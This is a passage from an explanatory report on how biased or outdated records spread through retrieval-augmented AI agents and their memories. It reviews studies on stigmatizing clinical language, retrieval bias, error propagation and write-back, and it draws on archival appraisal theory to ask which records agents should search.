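Estimates of how common stigmatizing wording is depend heavily on the definition. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* found terms from a list of stigmatizing words in 0.6% of 15 million medical notes, although 15.9% of homeless patients had at least one such note. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatizing language in about 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than about White patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that reported much higher rates, 42.8–59.1%, for several types of notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found four published word lists and no accepted standard.

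Language models can look for stigmatizing wording without a fixed list, but their results are very uneven. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) describes a study in which the largest model recognized 94% of stigmatizing notes but only 47% of neutral ones, while the smallest recognized 2% of stigmatizing notes and 99.7% of neutral ones. All the models improved when given an example of stigmatizing language.

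How useful the largest model would be depends on how common the wording is. If 2.5% of notes are stigmatizing, the share of its warnings that are correct is

(0.025 × 0.94) / (0.025 × 0.94 + 0.975 × 0.53) ≈ 0.04

The tool wrongly flags 53% of neutral notes. About 24 of every 25 warnings would be false alarms, but if half the notes were stigmatizing, 64% of the warnings would be correct. A hospital would therefore have to decide what counts as stigmatizing before it could tell whether such a tool was worth using.

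### Whether retrieval makes answers less fair

Biased coverage is harder to test than wording because researchers have to control a whole collection. For *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) assembled 64,142 sentences about gender, age, race and religion, pairing stereotypes with reversed versions, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". Models then answered questions with ten retrieved sentences in the context.

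Many of the questions had no answer in the information given. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to decide which of them was the secretary. The correct response is "unknown". The researchers measured bias on these questions as

D = (s − c) / n

where s is the number of stereotyped answers, c is the number of answers that reverse the stereotype, and n is the number of questions. If a model gives 20 stereotyped and 5 reversed answers to 100 questions, D is 15%. These are the percentages for gender from five of the 16 models, using the instruction-tuned versions of the open models:

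| Model | No documents | Stereotypes only | Mixed collection | Reversed stereotypes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.83 | 6.30 | 0.69 | −10.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.02 | 24.01 | 15.43 | 10.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Retrieving stereotypes raised the bias scores of all 16 models, including models with almost no bias of their own. Zhang and colleagues write that retrieving reversed stereotypes lowered every model's score, but in their results three scores rose slightly. The retrieved documents made much less difference when the question included enough information to answer it.

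Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval can reduce bias. Their models searched Wikipedia articles or general web pages, which contain far fewer stereotypes than Zhang and colleagues' collection. On a combined set of bias tests with its own scale, retrieval from either collection lowered Llama-3-8B's bias score from 2.72 to about 2.3. When the researchers also asked the model to reason step by step, retrieval raised the score from 2.77 to 3.41 or 3.53, depending on the collection. They ran each test once, on small and fairly old models, so it is uncertain whether current reasoning models behave the same way.

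The results are compatible if the effect of retrieval depends mainly on what the collection contains. A company's files differ from both a list of stereotypes and a general encyclopedia, so we can't predict from either study whether searching them would make an agent fairer.

### Past decisions as a source of bias

The recorded decision may be the part of a case file most likely to carry bias forward. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request for something like a refund, and three similar past cases. They told the models to decide by applying the policy, then changed the decisions recorded on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" and kept everything else the same.

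In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved the request in six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, but approved it all six times when they were marked as approved. Across 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, changing the past cases from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

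The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. A borderline request may look weaker next to strong ones. A history of correct approvals could therefore help or hurt a new applicant, depending on whether the agent sees the decisions.

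These figures are close to the worst case for the effect of recorded decisions. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and all three past cases were near-copies of the request with the same outcome. In the same experiment, switching the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request. The study did not compare groups of applicants. But if a company's staff used to refuse borderline requests from one branch more often than from others, an agent that retrieves similar cases from the same branch could continue the pattern, even if the written policy treats every branch alike.

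More ordinary differences in style seem to matter less. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Unlike the stigmatizing notes, the rewritten complaints did not cast doubt on anyone. On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the share of complainants awarded money differed by no more than 0.5 percentage points between groups. However, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. The bias against any group was therefore small, but the inconsistency is a real problem for the individuals affected.

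### Bias from the search itself

A retriever can select an unbalanced set of passages even from a balanced collection. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) tested embedding-based retrievers with pairs of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The retrievers favored documents that were short, matched the question near the beginning, repeated names or used the question's exact words. When a document without the answer had several of these features, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Giving a language model the documents that the retrievers favored lowered its performance by 34% compared with giving it no documents.

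These preferences could easily affect searches of a personnel file. A manager's two-line summary that repeats an employee's name might rank above the employee's own four-page statement if the statement's main point comes on page three. The effect may be smaller in a real company, because the test documents were artificial and splitting statements into chunks would reduce the differences in length.

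Retrievers can also favor machine-written passages over human ones with a similar meaning, which researchers call source bias. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) lists several earlier explanations, including that retrievers are built from models similar to those that write the text and that they favor predictable wording. The paper attributes the preference to training. In the examples that teach a retriever which passages are relevant, superficial features happen to correlate with relevance, so the retriever learns to rank passages with those features higher. Machine-written text has more of them. If a company's agents write polished summaries of its case files, the summaries may rank above the notes they came from.

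### Whether a capable model could correct the bias

It is tempting to answer that a good enough model would know that records can be biased and allow for it. In the warehouse example, the correction is simple arithmetic. Dividing each number of reports by the share of near misses that the manager reports gives

North: 36 / 0.90 = 40
South: 10 / 0.25 = 40

But the agent needs each manager's reporting rate, which the reports don't contain. If it guessed that South's manager reports half of all near misses, it would estimate 20 near misses at South and still send the inspector to North. Knowing that managers generally under-report does not help much, because the comparison depends on how much each of these two managers under-reports.

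The same information determines what a missing record means. Suppose that 20% of drivers have a near miss in a given year, and that an agent finds no report on a certain driver. If p is the share of drivers who have a near miss, r is the chance that the manager reports it, and managers never file false reports, then

P(near miss | no report) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

At North, where r is 0.90, the probability falls from 20% to about 2%, so the absence of a report is good evidence of a clean year. At South, where r is 0.25, it falls only to about 16%. For agency drivers, whose near misses nobody reports, r is 0 and the probability stays at 20%. An agent that treats "no report" as "no near miss" would give all these drivers the same clean record, and would be wrong most often about the drivers whose near misses are least likely to be reported.

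Recognizing that wording is biased is not enough to remove its effect. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, even trainees who recognized the note's language as stigmatizing were more likely to form a negative view of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had shown the most bias for each medical condition. Setting the model to reason at length reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Having it first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

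They conclude that models have difficulty identifying stigmatizing language. Another possible reason is that rewriting cannot restore what the note's author left out. A model can change "poorly compliant" to "has not taken the drug regularly", but it can't recover the fact that the patient was unable to get a refill, because the author wrote the biased phrase instead of that explanation.

Rewriting records in a standard form works best when the original contains everything that matters. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same odds as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure changed the category of a model's advice in 32.4% of cases, though it rarely turned a yes into a no. Putting the odds into a standard form first reduced this to 6.7%. When Priest had complaints rewritten in one plain style, GPT-4o-mini's gap by education shrank by 94% and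 its gap by social class by 87%. But the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system's decisions, and it did not make individual decisions more consistent.

Zhang and colleagues had some success with neutral summaries of the retrieved sentences. On the questions with no answer, the summaries reduced GPT-3.5's gender bias from 14.53% to 6.38%, whereas showing the model four examples of unbiased answers raised it to 25.20%. Cleaning up the text before the model reads it therefore seems more promising than telling the model how to behave. However, a summary of South's ten reports would still leave out the other 30 near misses.

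### Whether agents say that the records are insufficient

When the records cannot settle a question, the best answer is usually to say so. GPT-5.4 did this for every unanswerable question in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, where the information was simply missing. Saying so is harder when the search returns text that suggests an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the correct answer to an unanswerable question was "unknown", so every stereotyped answer was a failure and the bias scores give a minimum failure rate. With stereotypes in the context, that minimum was 24% of the gender questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.7% for o4-mini.

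Even harmless documents can make a model less likely to say it doesn't know an answer. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and three other models with document collections in which 0–100% of the items were unfair. Making 20% of the items unfair was enough to produce biased answers. Even with no unfair items, retrieval made the models more confident, so they replied "I do not know" less often and gave more biased answers. This may be partly because the clean collection for the question-answering test paired questions with definite correct answers, which could have led the models to give definite answers too.

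Agents that take actions have a similar weakness. In Zhao and Lin's tests, they sometimes went ahead even though the researchers had hidden the deciding evidence. None of these experiments covers the situation at South, where the agent has ten relevant and accurate reports and no sign that there should be 40. To recognize that ten is too few, the agent would need to know how the company collects its reports. Otherwise, it can accurately say that it found ten reports from South and 36 from North, but it can't conclude that South is safer.

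## How a flaw spreads through an agent's steps and into new records

A wrong recommendation usually spreads beyond the person who receives it. Someone acts on it, and then another person or, increasingly, an agent records what was done. The mistake can then enter the files that agents search next time.

An agent *carries* an error when it takes the error from a record into one output, such as a recommendation. Later steps *amplify* the error when they apply it to more decisions or give it more authority. A person or an agent *reproduces* the error by writing it into a new record, which can remain after the company corrects or deletes the original. This often happens through write-back, in which an agent stores its output where it or other agents will later read it.

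### From an old rule to a precedent

Suppose the purchasing agent finds record A, the policy from 2022, and tells the employee that one quote is enough for laptops costing 8,000. A manager approves the purchase on that advice. The agent then drafts the minutes of the purchasing meeting, including an entry about the laptops (record E), and files them on the shared drive. Two months later, another agent gets a question about a purchase of 9,000 and finds record E.

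| Step | What someone says or writes | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "One quote is enough for 8,000" | The agent carries it over from A |
| Approval | "Approved" | The manager acts on it |
| Minute (E) | "Laptops, 8,000, approved. One quote sufficient." | The agent reproduces it in a new record |
| Second recommendation | "The company accepts one quote for purchases of this size" | The second agent amplifies it into a general practice |

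E is harder to catch than A. It is a genuine record, and it correctly reports that the manager approved the purchase. It is newer than B, the policy that lowered the limit to 5,000, so a search that favors recent records will rank E above B. E doesn't mention A, so a register showing that B replaced A would not lead anyone to E. A reader also can't tell from E whether the manager knowingly waived the current limit or had never heard of it.

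Yao, Yang and colleagues found that recorded decisions on similar cases can also strongly influence a language model. If the purchase of 9,000 goes through, its minute will leave the next agent with two precedents, neither of them independent of A.

### How often one flawed record changes an answer

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent carries an error from its memory into an answer. Their agent talks with a user over many sessions and stores what it learns as short records. The researchers chose questions that the agent answered correctly, then planted a plausible wrong value in the records that held the answer. The agent continued to the end of the conversation, merging new information into its records as usual, and answered the question again. Rerunning a conversation can change an answer by chance, so the researchers also ran a control in which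 they only reordered the sentences in the same records.

After 133 such distortions, the agent gave a wrong answer 45% of the time, against 2% after the control edits, a difference of 43 percentage points. The researchers also tried removing the needed fact instead of changing it. The results depended heavily on whether the agent's memory still held the correct fact somewhere else:

| Planted error | Correct fact available elsewhere | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control |
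|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | No | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| Wrong value | Yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |
| Missing fact | No | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Missing fact | Yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |

A wrong value raised failures by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when it had some. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the agent quoted the altered record as its evidence, so someone who checked the citation would have found a record that supported the answer.

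These rates apply to errors already known to mislead the model, because Jiang and colleagues kept a distortion only if the altered records, read alone, made the model give the planted value. They also planted one error at a time, whereas the purchasing company has three records with the wrong limit and one with the right one.

### Whether later steps make an error worse

An agent's error often starts well before anyone can see it. In the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) note that errors in an agent's intermediate steps can spread and accumulate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded links between the first error and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the task and passed it to another agent, and someone then acted on it. Agents usually reported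 an invented fact within a few turns, but tended to carry a misread observation further before it surfaced. A purchasing agent that reads A as the current rule is misreading an observation, since the text it relies on is real.

In 90% of the failed runs from one system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error but did not use it. The study looked only at failures, so this figure doesn't show how often contradicting evidence stops an error.

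Errors can also fade. For *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations of 15 turns between a simulated user and a small language model with a memory. At turn 3, they replaced the model's reply with one containing a false statement, then tracked that statement through the remaining 12 turns. One turn after the replacement, Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained the false statement 58 percentage points more often than in a clean version of the conversation. By the last turn, the difference had fallen to 4 points. For OLMo3-7B, it fell from 64 points to 7.

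However, the error lasted longer in the models' memory than in their ordinary replies, and a direct question could still elicit it. A memory that the model rewrote after every turn gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange as a separate entry kept it. Company files are more like the second design, because nobody rewrites old minutes. Xiao and colleagues excluded conversations in which the false statement never reached the memory, so their results describe what happens after an error is stored, not how often errors are stored.

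The best evidence of amplification comes from agents that learn from their own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three: EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver, which plans a car's path, and an agent that classifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent retrieves the most similar past tasks and uses its solutions to them as examples. The researchers varied the rule for adding new solutions to memory and measured the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly:

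| Rule for adding to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every solution | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add if a language model approves it | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add if it agrees with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored solution. This helps if the stored solution is right, but otherwise it spreads the mistake to the new task.

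To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored solutions with correct ones. The performance gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or when a language model did the checking. This may be partly because the agent's own solutions gradually outnumbered the 180 correct examples it started with, so it encountered errors more often, even if each error was no more harmful than before. With strict checking, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own solutions than with the correct ones.

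### Errors written back in new words

An agent can bring back a mistaken rule by inferring it from records of actions that followed it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that follows a mistaken rule from its memory and leaves a task log showing that it did so. A model that later summarizes the log to draw lessons for future tasks can infer the rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. In the purchasing company, an agent could read a year of minutes, notice that purchases of around 8,000 went through with one quote, and write a "guide to purchasing practice" that contains A's limit without ever having read A.

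Wang and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that wrote itself guidance from its logs. One version discarded the guidance after each task, and the other stored it for later tasks. These are the percentages of new tasks completed after ten rounds of learning:

| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
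| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the guidance worked better every time, by a wide margin for the weaker model. But stored guidance can do harm even when it is correct, for instance if it does not suit the new task.

The researchers also checked more directly whether bad guidance tends to come from earlier bad guidance. They flagged a piece of stored guidance if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, guidance with a flagged ancestor was more likely to be flagged itself, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is consistent with flawed guidance producing more flawed guidance but doesn't establish it, because hard tasks could make both the ancestor and the descendant look bad. The paper also doesn't report how many pieces of guidance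 were in each group.

When several agents share a memory, one agent's error becomes available to all of them. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents work for six rounds on invented scenarios. The agents read claims from a common store and proposed new ones, and a separate model then answered questions from the store alone. If the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the model repeated the claim 97–99% of the time. This held for Claude Opus 5 and for three small open models.

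A high rate is unsurprising because the model had no other source to consult, but an agent that finds only record E is in much the same position. *BusMA* (2026) describes a similar failure. One agent retrieved wrong information from the web, and the agent responsible for the final answer accepted it. That second agent had no search tool, so it could not check the information.

### Whether correcting the original is enough

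Suppose the company discovers the mistake, withdraws A and corrects the copies in C and D. Record E is unchanged, and so is anything an agent has derived from E.

Agent memories have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, with later memories drawing on earlier ones. Deleting the message that a user points to leaves the memories derived from it in place. Wang and colleagues show formally that deleting only one stored summary likewise leaves every summary derived from it.

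According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), no database system re-evaluates the facts that depend on a fact that has changed. One memory system, Zep, can mark a project's old deadline as invalid, but it does not then re-evaluate the meetings and staff assignments planned around that deadline. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the reliability of such updates an open question.

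A company could instead leave the old rule in place and mark it as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this approach in five agent-memory systems, using nine scenarios and nine models, including GPT-5.5. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent choose an action. One revoked policy allowed a software release with a single reviewer, much like the rule about a single quote.

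Two of the five systems returned both policies, one of them only with a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents had little chance of doing better, because they received only the text of the policies, without the dates or the revocation mark, which was stored in the database. Shen and colleagues propose a filter between the memory and the agent that withholds revoked policies. It works where the system gives the filter access to the mark, or where the returned policies give incompatible values.

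Withdrawing a flawed record only partly solves the problem. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents on 150 tasks with a correct memory, a corrupted one, or neither. Removing the corrupted memory reduced the harm, but the agents then lacked information they needed to finish the task.

Another option is to give the model a correction alongside the old material. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Precomputed memory is a model's saved internal state from processing a text, which it can reuse instead of processing the text again. The old material was a 6,000-token text with one outdated fact, supplied either as ordinary text or as precomputed memory. Shepard used only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one.

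Many of the questions required two facts, such as the price of an item and the limit that applies to it. Placing a single correction next to the outdated text produced the right answer to only about a third of these questions. When the correction was among 512 updates, most of them about other facts, pasting in all the updates produced the right answer to 9% of questions. Searching the updates for the relevant one raised this to 23.5%.

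The wording of the correction mattered far more than how Shepard delivered it:

| Form of the correction | Used by the model |
|---|---|
| A sentence that names the question it answers | 93% |
| The new fact on its own | 44% |
| A realistic revision, written like the original text | about 34% |
| A labeled new value that doesn't name the question | 11% |

A correction reading "How many quotes does a purchase of 8,000 need? More than one, since March 2025" might therefore work better than "limit revised to 5,000". But the model accepted false values almost as readily as true ones when the sentence named the question, so its response depended more on the wording than on whether the value was correct. A newer model would probably do better on all of these forms.

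Shepard concludes that rebuilding the memory is more dependable than adding corrections, but rebuilding is expensive. In a separate test, a compressed memory of patient records was given 13 new records, one after another. Updating it with only the newest record each time cost about a fifteenth as much as rebuilding it, but after all 13 updates the memory was not measurably better than one that had never been updated. Including half of the older training material in each update maintained quality at about half the cost of rebuilding. Because the test added new records and did not correct old ones, it is stronger evidence about the cost of updating than about how well updating repairs flaws.

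Xiao and colleagues measured what a more thorough repair achieves. Three turns after planting the false statement, they restored some parts of the conversation to their clean state and measured how much of the error's influence remained in later answers:

| What the researchers restored | Reduction in the error's influence |
|---|---|
| The dialogue, including the user's questions | 27.5% |
| The memory | 70.2% |
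| Both | 98.3% |

Restoring both almost completely undoes the mistake, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had a clean copy of everything the error had affected. The purchasing company has no such copy, so it can't restore the minutes to what they would have been if the manager had seen record B. Nobody knows whether the manager would have asked for a second quote, bought cheaper laptops or bought none.

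Repairing derived records one by one is also difficult. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that they come in many forms, that an attempted repair can fail, and that one corrected item may have to wait for another. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains that removing a single message may require deleting a whole summary that drew on many other messages. For example, if a quarterly report covers 40 purchases and one approval was a mistake, deleting the report would lose 39 correct entries.

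The company would probably do best to keep the minute, E, and add a note such as "approved under the 2022 policy, which no longer applied". The minute would remain evidence of what the manager did, and the note would warn an agent not to treat it as a precedent. To add the note, someone has to know that E came from A, which isn't recorded in E.

### A simple model of growth

Whether flawed records multiply depends on how many new ones each produces and how many of those somebody catches. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each flawed record leads to r new flawed records, and that people or software catch a share c of the new ones before anyone uses them. Starting from F₀ flawed records, the number of new ones in generation n is

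Fₙ = F₀ × [r(1 − c)]ⁿ

The number grows if r(1 − c) is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. With r = 1.5 and 100 flawed records to begin with:

| Share caught (c) | r(1 − c) | New flawed records, generation 5 | New flawed records, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 59 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 249 | 619 |

A fairly small change in checking can determine whether the chain shrinks or grows. It shrinks when c is above 1 − 1/r, which here is one third, and grows when c is below that. Even a shrinking chain can do a lot of damage. With c = 0.4, the original 100 records lead to another 900 before the chain dies out.

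It helps to break r down into the number of later tasks in which an agent reads the flawed record (m), the share of those in which it repeats the error (a), and the share of the resulting outputs that someone stores where agents will search (s):

r = m × a × s

For example, m = 5, a = 0.6 and s = 0.5 give r = 1.5. If the company kept more of its agents' drafts out of the search index, lowering s to 0.3, r would fall to 0.9. Even if c were only 0.2, r(1 − c) would then be 0.72, and the chain would die out. Limiting write-back can therefore be as effective as better checking.

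Real growth would level off. If the company makes 200 purchases a year between 5,000 and 10,000, it can make at most 200 such mistaken approvals a year. An agent's search also returns only a few results, so r would fall as flawed records accumulated and displaced one another. c would change too, because one audit could catch many flawed records at once. None of the experiments described here measured r. Wang and colleagues estimated how often guidance with a flagged ancestor is itself flagged, but they stress that this is not a growth factor, because it does not count how many descendants each piece of guidance has.

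### What can stop an error

Redundant evidence makes a large difference, as the drop from 68 points to 10 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows. Their agent also repaired some errors by accident, because later merges can bring the correct fact back. By the end of the conversation, the planted error had disappeared from the altered records in 20% of the distortions and 35% of the omissions. In the purchasing case, one message from the finance department that mentions the limit of 5,000 might be enough to make an agent look further. The strongest agents in Zhao and Lin's tests rarely took a prohibited action when the deciding notice was available. An agent that searches again before each approval therefore has a new chance to find B, unlike one that relies on its earlier notes.

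Checking solutions before storing them can also work, but the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the check. The strict rule in Xiong and colleagues' study turned a memory that harmed the agents into one that helped them. The researchers also tested deleting stored solutions that had led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check identified the poor results, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did, apparently because the model sometimes misjudged good solutions and removed them.

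An agent can't reliably check its own memory. Jiang and colleagues had a model check each of its answers against its stored records and repair any errors it found. This corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong. For two thirds of a set of wrong answers caused by planted distortions, the model found nothing wrong at first. An error that appears consistently throughout the memory passes any check that uses only the memory. The researchers' method can rewrite a record from the original conversation, which helps when the agent made the mistake while taking notes. It wouldn't help the purchasing agent, whose original source is record A.

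Li and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which claims could enter the shared store. A rule requiring two independent sources admitted 12–31% of the false claims and only 5–13% of the true ones, depending on the model. A tool that merged duplicates made the store tidier but not much more accurate. The best rule admitted a claim only if it came from a current source labeled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. With this rule, the model that answered from the store gave the false answer in 6–9% of tests, against 22–47% for the other rules that still let it answer most questions. But the rule relies on the label, and the minutes of a purchasing meeting would very likely count as an authoritative source, so E could pass.

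### From agents' memories to shared records

Most of these experiments tested a memory that one model writes and reads, and several used small or old models. Company records have many authors, and people read them between one agent's step and the next. The manager might know about B, or the accounting software might block a purchase with only one quote. None of these studies includes such checks, which would stop many errors at the first approval.

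Other differences make shared records riskier. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how an item in one assistant's memory can become context for a whole team, an instruction to another agent, or a lasting document that people also read. It lists several unsolved problems, such as finding every affected item derived from the original and notifying users of other agents. Official rules on records may also require a company to keep the minute, so it may be unable to delete it. The redundant evidence that protected Jiang and colleagues' agent was correct, but most of the redundant evidence about the purchasing limit is wrong.

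Companies also get less feedback. Xiong and colleagues could compare every solution with a known answer, and an agent that fails a household task finds out at once. A purchase made with one quote looks like a success because the laptops arrive, the supplier gets paid, and nobody learns what a second quote would have saved. An agent that judged past decisions by their results would treat record E as a good example.

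## Choosing which records an agent may use

Finding and repairing every record an error has spread to is slow and sometimes impossible, so a company may prefer to decide in advance which records its agents can search. Archivists make a similar decision when they appraise records, which means judging which ones have value, for what purpose and for how long. They have never agreed on who should decide or by what standard, but each of their main theories can help a company prepare its files for an agent.

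### Three theories of appraisal

Jenkinson thought that archivists should not select records. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, explains that Jenkinson considered records impartial partly because nobody had kept them with historians in mind. An archivist who chose among them would add personal judgment to the collection, and nobody could predict what later researchers would need. In his view, only the office that created the records could properly destroy them, and only for its own practical reasons. Late in his career, Jenkinson accepted that some selection for research was inevitable, but he still did not consider it the archivist's job.

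He gave offices a "Golden Rule" for deciding what to keep. If an accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor should be able to carry on the work from the files with the least possible inconvenience. This is a good test for a company that plans to use an AI agent because the agent, much like that successor, has the files but not the staff's knowledge of which ones to ignore. The purchasing company fails the test, since a newcomer who found records A, C and D first would buy laptops for 8,000 with one quote.

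Leaving the choice to the creator also lets an office destroy whatever embarrasses it. Cook (1997), in *What is Past is Prologue*, doubts that creators can decide fairly what to keep beyond the little they need for legal obligations and short-term accountability. In the United States, the volume of paper made selection unavoidable. The National Archives inherited about a million meters of federal records when it opened in 1934, and by 1943 the total was growing by 600,000 meters a year.

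Schellenberg (1956), in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, wrote for that situation. He argued that scholars could not find their way through such quantities, so archivists had to reduce them to make them useful. To decide what to keep, he distinguished two kinds of value:

- **Primary value** is a record's value to the agency that created it, for administrative, fiscal, legal and operating purposes.
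- **Secondary value** is its lasting value to other agencies and private users. It can be *evidential*, if the record shows how the agency was organized and what it did, or *informational*, if it describes people, things or events that the agency dealt with.

Record A no longer has primary value as the current purchasing rule, but it still has some for legal and fiscal purposes because the company may have to defend a purchase from 2023. It also has evidential value for anyone studying how the company controlled its spending. Whether to keep A is therefore a separate decision from whether an agent should use it to answer an employee today.

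Schellenberg wanted archivists to judge secondary value themselves, with advice from specialists. His successors relied heavily on what historians were likely to want, and the American archivist Gerald Ham complained that this made the archivist "a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography."

Cook's alternative, macroappraisal, starts with an organization's functions (the work it exists to do) and turns to its records only afterward. His guidelines for Canada's national archives, *Appraisal Methodology* (2001), describe a procedure that has roughly four steps:

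1. Study the organization's functions and judge how important each one is, using evidence such as legislation, budgets and effects on the public.
2. Find the office with the main responsibility for each important function.
3. Form a hypothesis about which records, and how many, would document the function well enough.
4. Spot-check actual records to test the hypothesis, looking for differences from what the research led you to expect.

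The Society of American Archivists calls the later work of judging the records themselves microappraisal. Starting with functions also helps archivists find duplicates. Four Canadian departments held records of the same home insulation programs, and Cook notes that archivists who appraised each department separately would probably have taken in four sets instead of one.

In the purchasing company, the finance department is responsible for controlling spending. Someone using macroappraisal would therefore go to that department's policy file, which contains records A and B, and would treat the limit in the onboarding guide as a copy, however closely the guide's wording matched an employee's question. A spot-check might also turn up record E, the minute of the laptop purchase, which shows that practice departed from policy. Cook wants archivists to look for such differences and to preserve accounts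 that compete with the official one.

Choosing the important functions still requires judgment. Duranti, whom Tschan quotes, objects that the method assumes "good provenance equals good content", and a finance department can indeed issue a policy with a mistake in it. Canada's archivists have used macroappraisal since 1991 and still draw on it, according to Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*. But they use it to find the best long-term sources on government activity, whereas an agent's index mostly serves current work.

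### Retention schedules

A retention schedule specifies how long to keep each type of record and what to do with it afterward, such as destroying it, reviewing it or sending it to an archive. It settles appraisal in advance, so employees don't have to judge every item. Library and Archives Canada used functional analysis to replace its general disposal schedules.

The UK Government's *AI Insights*, a guide for officials who manage digital records, recommends setting a retention rule whenever a team gets a new site, drive or account. At one department, staff requesting a new SharePoint site fill in a form about its purpose and value, and software then applies a retention label to everything in the site. For older material without a rule, the guide recommends a first review after 5 to 10 years and a second before 20 years, the deadline for departments to transfer records of historical value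 to the National Archives or another approved place.

Some retention schedules are much shorter. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* states that QChat, the state's chatbot, keeps its records for three months and disposes of them after six, so staff have to save anything important elsewhere.

A retention period determines how long a company keeps a record, which can differ from how long the record's contents apply. If the purchasing company has to keep each policy for seven years after replacing it, A will stay in its files until the end of February 2032, although its limit stopped applying in 2025. An agent with access to every retained record might repeat the old limit for all seven years. A short retention period can also lead the company to delete a chat thread that contains the only explanation of a rule still in force. The company therefore needs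 separate rules for which records to include in the agent's index.

### Destroying, excluding and labeling

The company can destroy record A, keep it but leave it out of the agent's index, or leave it in the index with a label such as "replaced by B on March 1, 2025". These choices have different effects on questions about the present and the past:

| Choice | Is one quote enough for 8,000 today? | Was it enough in 2023? |
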